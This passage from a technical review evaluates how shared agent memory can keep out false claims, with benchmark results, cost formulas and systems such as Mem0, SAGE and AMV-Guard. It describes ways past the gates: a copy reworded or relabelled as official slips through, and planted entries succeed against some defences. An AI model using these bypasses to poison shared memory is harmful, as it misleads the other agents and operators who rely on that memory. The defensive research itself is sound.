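| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independence rule | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Independence rule, true lineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independence rule, grouping by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |

Rewording a copy defeats the independence rule because the text is no longer similar enough to be detected as a copy. Rewording has no effect on the source-type gate, which does not check for copies, but relabelling the same copy raises adoption under that gate from 0% to 70%. An attacker could get past this gate just by making a document look official, and an agent could do so accidentally by copying a claim from the web into an internal register.

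One diagnostic version received the lineage that the researchers had set, which no real system would have in full, and rejected every copy. The other grouped sources whose texts imply each other, according to a language model trained for that comparison, and rejected most of the reworded copies. This looks like an easy improvement on text similarity, although it necessarily also merges two agents' separate observations if they write equivalent sentences. The independent restatements in the test evidently differed enough not to be merged.

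Further runs on the same two families tested whether the rules' decisions depend on a claim's truth or only on the form of its evidence. With true lineage, the independence rule also rejected every copy of a true claim. It admitted a false claim with an independent, officially labelled restatement in 95% of runs, and the equivalent true claim in 90%. Perfect lineage therefore removes copies but can't show that two separate sources are right. The source-type gate did no better, admitting the false claim in 95% of runs and the true one in every run. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so small differences mean little.

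### Mem0 and A-MemGuard in the same team

The researchers also ran parts of two published systems. The memory store in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) handles new facts much as the manager in Memory-R1 does. It keeps its contents consistent and free of repetition but doesn't test whether a new fact is true.

With Mem0 as the store and no other gate, the consumer adopted the false value in 51% of runs on Qwen, 32% on Gemma, 41% on Llama and 43% on Claude, close to the share-all rates. Mem0 merged 67% of admitted candidates on Gemma and 86% on Llama into existing memories, mostly by combining new versions of a false claim with the false entry already stored. When the source-type gate screened candidates before they reached Mem0, adoption rates were almost the same as with the gate alone.

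The researchers do not say which version of Mem0 they ran, and the product has changed. According to Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide for customers, the current default adds memories without overwriting or deleting any. It also stores agent-generated facts with the same weight as facts from users. Mem0 would therefore keep both an old entry and its correction, but it would also keep more of the agents' restatements.

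A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different memories lead to. The researchers applied its consistency check at admission to the candidate, its cited sources and the five closest entries in the store. The check rejected none of the false candidates with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Claude, it kept about half of all candidates private, including a third of the true ones, without stopping any false claims. Each false claim came with a source that supported it, so there was no inconsistency to detect.

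This test falls outside A-MemGuard's intended use, because Wei and colleagues designed it to run at retrieval. The result still supports Torres and colleagues' view that the method is poorly suited to stores of plain facts.

### Arrival order and the agents' own repetition

Ten pairs of runs differed only in the order in which two claims arrived. With Qwen, the order never changed how many true or false claims any rule admitted. Under share-all, it changed the count in six of the ten Gemma pairs and all ten Llama pairs, even though both models always produced their most likely output. Since share-all admits everything, the difference must come from what the agents wrote after reading the store. A gate tested on one ordering of the data may therefore give a different result on another.

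The billing case suggests that repetition makes a false entry dangerous. Researchers tested this directly by rerunning share-all on the 60 base configurations of Qwen and Claude without letting the agents read the store. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 candidates per run instead of 8.3, so about three-quarters of what they had written resulted from reading shared memory. The number of false entries barely changed, from 28 to 27, and adoption fell from 27% to 23%.

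In these runs, false claims came from the sources, and the agents' repetition mostly added agreement. This is only partly reassuring, because share-all admits claims without requiring agreement. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with rules that count support, where extra agreement could matter most.

They also compared the agents' wording with the sources and shared entries the agents cited. With Llama, tracing false claims through exact text, citations and declarations missed 1,524 false assertions across all the rules. With Claude, the same method wrongly flagged 839 candidates that asserted nothing false, mostly hedged comments that cited a false source. A store that used this method to revoke everything derived from a false source would have made both kinds of error.

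### What the consumer does with a false entry

When the store held one false entry and no competing true one, the consumer repeated the false value in 98% of runs with Qwen, 99% with Gemma and Llama, and 97% with Claude. Claude repeated it almost as often as the small models did, even though it is much stronger.

Much of this is explained by the instructions, which described the store as a memory of "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else, so it had no reason to doubt an entry and no way to check it. An operations agent that can query the cloud provider might catch the error. But many agents do treat shared memory as settled fact, and the rate suggests that almost every uncontested false entry relevant to a question will reach their answers.

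A competing true entry made a large difference. In 160 runs where the store held both a true and a false entry, the consumer gave only the false value in 15% and named both values in 46 runs. Counting the runs that named both, it mentioned the false value in 60% of cases with Qwen, 43% with Gemma, 33% with Llama and 16% with Claude, so the stronger model did help here. All of these runs came from concurrent-conflict scenarios, where an official document often supported the true entry, so the protection may be weaker elsewhere.

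The finding agrees with the hospital-records test of MINJA, where correct entries also acted as a defence. It is also a reason to keep unresolved contradictions visible. No rule in the benchmark used the store's functions for contesting or superseding an entry, so all 1,695 false entries admitted across the experiments stayed in the store. The test therefore does not show how much later correction would have helped.

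The protection weakened as false entries accumulated. With three or more false entries beside a single true one, the consumer gave only the false value in 42% of 24 runs. If region B is correct, the billing store is in this position, because it holds four entries for region A and one that contradicts them.

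## What the controls cost and how strict to make them

Tightening these controls usually keeps out more false entries, but it also adds computation to every write, delays other agents' use of a finding, withholds some true entries, and takes up reviewers' time. A gate can have a small effect on one of these and a large effect on another.

### Where the cost falls

The bookkeeping behind a controlled write takes almost no time. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that groups agents' tool calls into transactions, much as MemTX does with memory writes. Its bookkeeping took 7.7 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Numerical filters are also fast. The one in *MEMSAD* (2026), which looks for unusual entries, takes about 2 milliseconds per entry. Calls to a language model add far more overhead. MemTX's checks make no such calls, but in the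 tests by Li and colleagues, MemTX still used 16% to 26% more tokens than Collaborative Memory, one of the baselines.

The memory service can cause delay. In MemClaw, 1% of writes took more than 19 seconds. Agents can also be delayed by waiting for each other. In a test of Atomix with four agents, they waited 1,651 milliseconds per run with a single lock on the whole workflow and 635 milliseconds with transactions. A candidate that needs a second source or a human reviewer waits much longer, and in the meantime other agents have to look up the fact themselves or do without it.

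Withheld entries are harder to notice because an agent that lacks a fact may not know that the store rejected it. In CPB-Live's tests with Qwen, the source-type gate rejected about half of the true candidates. The agent completed about a third fewer legitimate tasks with SAGE-Mem than with a defence that works only at retrieval.

Accuracy scores can fail to show that a defence is dropping useful memories. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. One defence used a language model to judge each retrieved memory and dropped 2.2% of them. Since every question drew on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 drops, only two were justified. Accuracy did not measurably change, because many of the dropped memories were irrelevant and the questions could often be answered without the others. A defence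 that used the same model to screen messages as they arrived blocked only 0.4% of them. The retrieval filter was given neither the question nor the original message, so a filter with that information might make fewer mistakes.

### The SAGE novelty gate

Much of the computation on a write goes into working out whether the store already holds a fact. Mem0 calls a language model on each batch of new facts to decide whether to add, merge or ignore them. Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *SAGE*, replace most of these calls with arithmetic on embeddings. (SAGE is a different system from SAGE-Mem, the defence against poisoning.) For a candidate with embedding x and a store of N entries with embeddings m₁ to mₙ, where n = N, SAGE calculates

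s = (1/κ) log[(e^(κ m₁·x) + … + e^(κ mₙ·x)) / N]

Each product m·x measures how similar two embeddings are, and κ controls how much extra weight the closest entries get. SAGE converts the result into a novelty score, (1 − s)/2. It adds candidates that score well above a threshold and ignores those below it. A language model handles only the candidates in between, which made up about 10% of the total with GPT-4o-mini. The threshold falls as the store becomes more crowded, because new facts then tend to resemble old ones.

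On a benchmark of long conversations, using GPT-4o-mini, SAGE took an average of 1.76 seconds per call to add a batch of facts, compared with 5.38 for Mem0. Building the memory cost $0.36 with SAGE and $1.24 with Mem0. A language model scored the quality of SAGE's answers slightly lower on average (52.2 against 53.5). Most of the loss came from questions about when events happened, where SAGE scored 35.4 and Mem0 scored 42.7. With seven smaller models, SAGE's answers matched the reference wording slightly better than Mem0's.

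SAGE checks whether a fact is new but not whether it is true. If the store has no entry for billing, SAGE accepts a false claim about billing in region A because it is new. It may then treat a correct report about region B as a repeat, a problem MemClaw's duplicate filter also had. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE can drop distinct facts whose embeddings are similar.

Gates that score usefulness have a similar limit. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its gate, A-MAC, cut latency by 31% compared with memory systems that rely on a language model for admission decisions. But when Torres and colleagues tested A-MAC at its default settings against planted entries phrased as information, the attacks succeeded 84% of the time on average. These gates can reduce how many candidates reach the evidence check, but they can't replace it.

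### When to admit, reject or review

Suppose a candidate is true with probability p. Admitting it gains V if it is true and loses L if it is false. A review costs c and always gives the right answer, and rejecting the candidate gains nothing. The expected values are

admit: pV − (1 − p)L

review: pV − c

reject: 0

Reviewing keeps the full benefit of a true entry but replaces the expected loss, (1 − p)L, with the fixed cost c. Admitting without review is therefore better when (1 − p)L is less than c, which gives

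p > 1 − c/L

Rejecting without review is better when the expected benefit, pV, is less than c, which gives

p < c/V

With V = 10, L = 200 and c = 2, the store should admit candidates whose probability of being true is above 0.99, reject those below 0.20, and send the rest to a reviewer. A candidate with a 90% chance of being true still needs review, because a 10% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 20, ten times the cost of the review.

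This works only if the admission threshold is the higher of the two. As the review cost c rises, the thresholds get closer, and they meet when c = VL/(V + L), or about 9.5 in this example. Above that cost, no candidate is worth reviewing, and the store should admit a candidate whenever its p is above L/(V + L), here 0.95.

To estimate V and L, a team can run the same task with the correct memory, with a distorted version and with no memory, much as *Memory Is a Derivation* did. The difference between the correct memory and no memory gives V, and the difference between no memory and the distorted one gives L. The measure should reflect real consequences. Restarting billing in the wrong region does more damage than having to ask where it runs, but a benchmark may count a wrong answer and a missing answer as equal failures.

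The probability p is harder to estimate. A threshold of 0.99 assumes that 99 out of 100 candidates with that score are true, but a language model's stated confidence is rarely guaranteed to match how often the model is right. Copies also have to be merged before the calculation, or the four entries for region A could make the claim look certain enough to skip review.

### More readers and imperfect reviewers

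If ten agents will use an entry and each gains or loses separately, V and L are ten times larger, but the figure for the review is still 2. Almost every candidate is then worth reviewing, because one review protects ten readers. Multiplying the loss by the number of readers is reasonable for an uncontested entry, since the reader in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* nearly always repeated a false entry when it was uncontested.

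Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer admits a fraction t of true candidates and a fraction f of false ones, a review is worth

ptV − (1 − p)fL − c

Comparing this with the other two options gives new thresholds:

admit if p > [(1 − f)L − c] / [(1 − f)L + (1 − t)V]

reject if p < (fL + c) / (fL + tV)

The table applies them to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on both true and false candidates (t = 0.9, f = 0.1).

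| Situation | Reject below | Admit above |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, perfect review | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Ten readers, perfect review | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| One reader, reviewer right 90% of the time | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Ten readers, reviewer right 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.993 |

With the imperfect reviewer, who lets through one false claim in ten, the rejection threshold for one reader rises from 0.20 to 0.76, because each false entry that passes review still causes a loss of 200. Rejecting doubtful candidates is therefore better than sending them to this reviewer.

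Weak automatic checks do worse. With the same V and L, Zhang and Li's gate would be worth running only on candidates with a probability between 0.91 and 0.97, even if running it required no resources. This assumes the admission rates it had in long conversations (t = 0.58, f = 0.30).

### A day in the review queue

In their test on 120 candidates, Qi and colleagues found that GovMem sent 69% to a reviewer. If a team of agents produces 1,000 candidates a day and each review takes two minutes, that comes to

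1,000 × 0.69 × 2 = 1,380 minutes

or 23 hours of work a day. Three people working eight hours each could barely keep up. If one busy day brought 1,200 candidates, they would finish it 3.6 hours behind and, with only one spare hour a day, need nearly four days to catch up. With two reviewers, the queue would grow by 210 candidates every day. Two minutes is also optimistic for a disputed entry, where the reviewer has to compare passages, dates and lineage.

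At the rate in the same test, the simpler rule of reviewing every candidate that lacks independent support would take about 16 hours a day. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge would take about 12.5 hours a day but would admit more unsafe candidates.

When there are more candidates than reviewers can handle, a team should start with those for which admitting and rejecting without review are about equally good, and reject those with lower p unread. A perfect review gains the smaller of pV and (1 − p)L, minus c, over the better of admitting and rejecting without review. With the original values, the gain is 1 at p = 0.3 and 7 at p = 0.9, and it is highest at about p = 0.95, where the two choices are equally good.

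A long queue also makes the reviews less reliable. Billing may have moved by the time someone confirms it is in region A, so a candidate needs an expiry time or another check of its source before admission. Hurried reviewers may also approve more false claims, which raises f and makes each review less useful.

### AMV-Guard and the check before an action

Much of the effort of reviewing every candidate goes to facts that no agent will use for anything important. A store can instead postpone some checks until an agent is about to act on an entry. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (October 2026) tests this approach with a system called AMV-Guard. In its example, an agent can use a delivery address saved sixty days ago to send printed documents without checking it. Before shipping something valuable, the agent should confirm the address, and it should decline to ship if it can't.

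AMV-Guard works between the agent's plan and its tools.

1. The agent proposes an action. AMV-Guard examines it only if it would change something or have outside consequences.
2. A language model and a set of rules about each tool list the remembered facts that the action depends on. For a billing restart, these would include the region.
3. A statistical model estimates the chance that each fact is wrong, using features such as its age, its source and how many entries support or contradict it.
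4. AMV-Guard compares the cost of each available check with the loss it could prevent by changing the decision. It runs the most worthwhile check, updates its estimates and repeats the comparison.
5. When no further check is worth its cost, the agent proceeds or abstains. If a check shows that a required fact is probably wrong, the agent has to reconsider its plan.

Checking is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stored region is wrong, declining to restart costs 10, and a check costs 1 and is right 90% of the time. If L is the loss from restarting in the wrong region, the expected costs are

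restart without checking: 0.1L

check, and restart only if the region is confirmed: 2.8 + 0.01L

decline: 10

The 2.8 is the cost of the check plus the expected cost of declining, which the agent does in the 18% of cases where the check reports that the region is wrong. The 0.01L accounts for the 1% chance that the region is wrong and the check misses it. The agent minimizes expected cost by restarting unchecked when L is below about 31, checking when L is between 31 and 720, and declining without checking when L is higher. Above 720, the check is too unreliable for even a positive result to justify its cost. Higher stakes therefore justify checking only up to a limit, and a more reliable check would raise that limit.

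### How AMV-Guard performed

The researchers tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments. ToolSandbox had 640 test cases, run three times each, in which agents sent messages or changed device settings based on memories that might be out of date. AppWorld had 100 tasks, each run once with current memories and once with stale ones. For AppWorld, the researchers used a simplified version of the system. Each cell below gives the ToolSandbox result, then the AppWorld result. "Approved action taken" is the share of cases in which the agent carried out an action the gate had approved.

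| Policy | Harmful actions passed | Average cost of checks | Approved action taken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% / 19.0% | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 68.2% / 35.5% |
| Check everything | 23.7% / 6.3% | 1.98 / 5.60 | 62.7% / 37.4% | 74.6% / 11.0% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% / 8.4% | 1.84 / 2.66 | 38.8% / 59.5% | 72.3% / 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% / 7.9% | 1.22 / 2.09 | 44.2% / 57.4% | 73.9% / 28.0% |

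Checking everything did not stop all harm on ToolSandbox, because some checks were unreliable and this policy didn't weigh the remaining risk before acting. AMV-Guard passed no harmful actions there and spent 34% less on checks than a version that chose its checks in advance. Agents could still complete a task without an approved action, for example if a check showed the task was already done. Harm occurred in 7.0% of all ToolSandbox runs, including runs where the agent had planned the wrong action.

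The AppWorld results are weaker. AMV-Guard let through slightly fewer harmful actions than the version with fixed checks and cost 21% less, but it completed fewer tasks. With only 100 tasks, these small differences in harm and completion could be due to chance.

In a separate test, the researchers held the action and memories fixed and varied only the loss from a mistake. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It let through no harmful actions at high loss, but at medium loss it let them through in 64.2% of cases. The gate's decisions therefore depend heavily on the losses the operator assigns. If the operator sets the loss from a wrong restart too low, AMV-Guard will let restarts go ahead on bad information.

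The gate also depends on good estimates of how often memories are wrong. When it used raw confidence scores instead of the trained estimates, it ran no checks and passed harmful actions in 65.8% of cases. Even after training, the estimated and actual error rates differed by about 8 percentage points on average. The trained estimates are good enough to separate a doubtful address from a reliable one, but not to support an admission threshold of 0.99.

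All the tests used simulated tools, and the reported harm includes only consequences the simulators can score. The researchers say AMV-Guard is not a substitute for human approval of irreversible actions.

### Dividing the work between the two checks

Suppose the operations team produces 1,000 candidates a day but takes only 50 actions that need protection, each based on two remembered facts. Checking those facts before each action takes 100 checks a day, instead of the 1,000 needed to check every candidate, and each check uses the current state of the service. But this approach doesn't protect the answers, summaries and plans that other agents base on unchecked entries, and the original source may have disappeared by the time anyone needs it.

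A filter that judges memories on every retrieval may assess the same entry many times. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) compared such a filter with a gate that scored entries once, when they were written. The gate was about as accurate at one-ninth of the query-time cost. With eight misleading entries for every correct one, the gate still got every answer right and the filter got none. But all the misleading entries came from sources with low reputations, the gate had access to those reputations, and this comparison had only one run per setting.

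An action check can also make a looser write gate acceptable. If it stops 90% of the harm from false entries, L in the earlier example falls from 200 to 20, and the admission threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.90. Candidates between 0.90 and 0.99 then no longer need a reviewer.

### Strictness by risk

The table applies the rule to three kinds of entry, with V = 10, c = 2 and a perfect reviewer. The losses are illustrative.

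| Entry | Loss if false | Reject below | Admit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private note for one agent | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Shared, low-stakes fact | 20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Entry that authorises an irreversible action | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.999 |

Reviewing an agent's private notes isn't worth the effort, so a format check, a filter for passwords and other secrets, a recorded source and an expiry date are probably enough. A note needs a stricter check if an agent later proposes it for shared memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) tested a defence with separate gates for writing, sharing, retrieval and transfer between agents. Removing the gate between private and shared memory did the most damage. The score for correct task results fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and the measure of damage through retrieval rose from 0.9% to 14.5%.

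**Shared, low-stakes facts** need staging, an evidence check, merging of copies and a search for contradictions, but most don't need human review. The store can keep a claim from a weak source as a statement about that source, such as "the log lists billing in region A", instead of rejecting it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) stores all claims from outside material this way and limits what they may be used for. With GPT-5.6-terra, planted content entered its memory in 38.0% of attacks, but only 2.6% of attacks succeeded. The agent also recalled more legitimate information than it did without a defence, so an agent can be made safer without withholding all suspicious material.

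**Entries that authorise irreversible actions** should have independent confirmation from an authoritative source and a live check just before the action, with a person's approval where the damage would be serious. When another process summarises the entry, the summary also has to preserve who the source was and what authority it had. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem that varies only the source's authority while keeping the claim and the later task the same. For example, "send refunds to the new account" may be a valid instruction from the account's owner but not from an incoming email, and a summary that drops the sender makes the two look identical.

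The risk of relying on an entry can't always be known when it is stored. An address used to send a leaflet today may be used for a valuable shipment next month. Each entry should therefore record how strictly it was checked, so that an agent has to get it checked again before using it for something riskier.

### What to measure

A team needs figures for all four costs as well as for safety, because a gate can reach a false admission rate of zero by rejecting everything. Gao and colleagues tested such a policy to show what is lost by doing so.

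- **Both admission rates.** Measure the fraction of true candidates admitted and the fraction of false candidates admitted on a labelled sample from the team's own work. Count distinct facts as well as candidates, because agents may propose the same fact many times.
- **Review burden.** Record the fraction of candidates sent to a reviewer and the minutes each one takes.
- **Queue age.** Track the oldest waiting candidate and the slowest 5%, as well as the average. Also count the candidates that were out of date by the time someone reviewed them.
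- **Time to availability.** Measure from the original observation until another agent can retrieve the accepted entry. In a lightly loaded test, Margalit and colleagues found that a MemClaw entry became visible about 0.8 seconds after the write, but this does not include time spent in the writing step, in staging or with a reviewer.
- **Task success with and without the control.** Keep the model and tasks the same, and repeat the runs. In Bhowmik's study, a defence that never blocked anything still appeared to change accuracy on one conversation by 9 points, because the memory system had built a slightly different store. An earlier version of the study blamed the retrieval filter for a 4.4-point loss, about two-thirds of which came from running it with a different model.
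- **Recovery from a planted error.** Put a harmless false entry in a test copy of the store and let agents build on it, then revoke it. Measure how long detection takes, how many of the derived entries the system withdraws, and how many true entries it removes by mistake. Li and colleagues report a related score, rollback recall, on which MemTX got between 0.96 and 1.00 and Collaborative Memory got 0.83.
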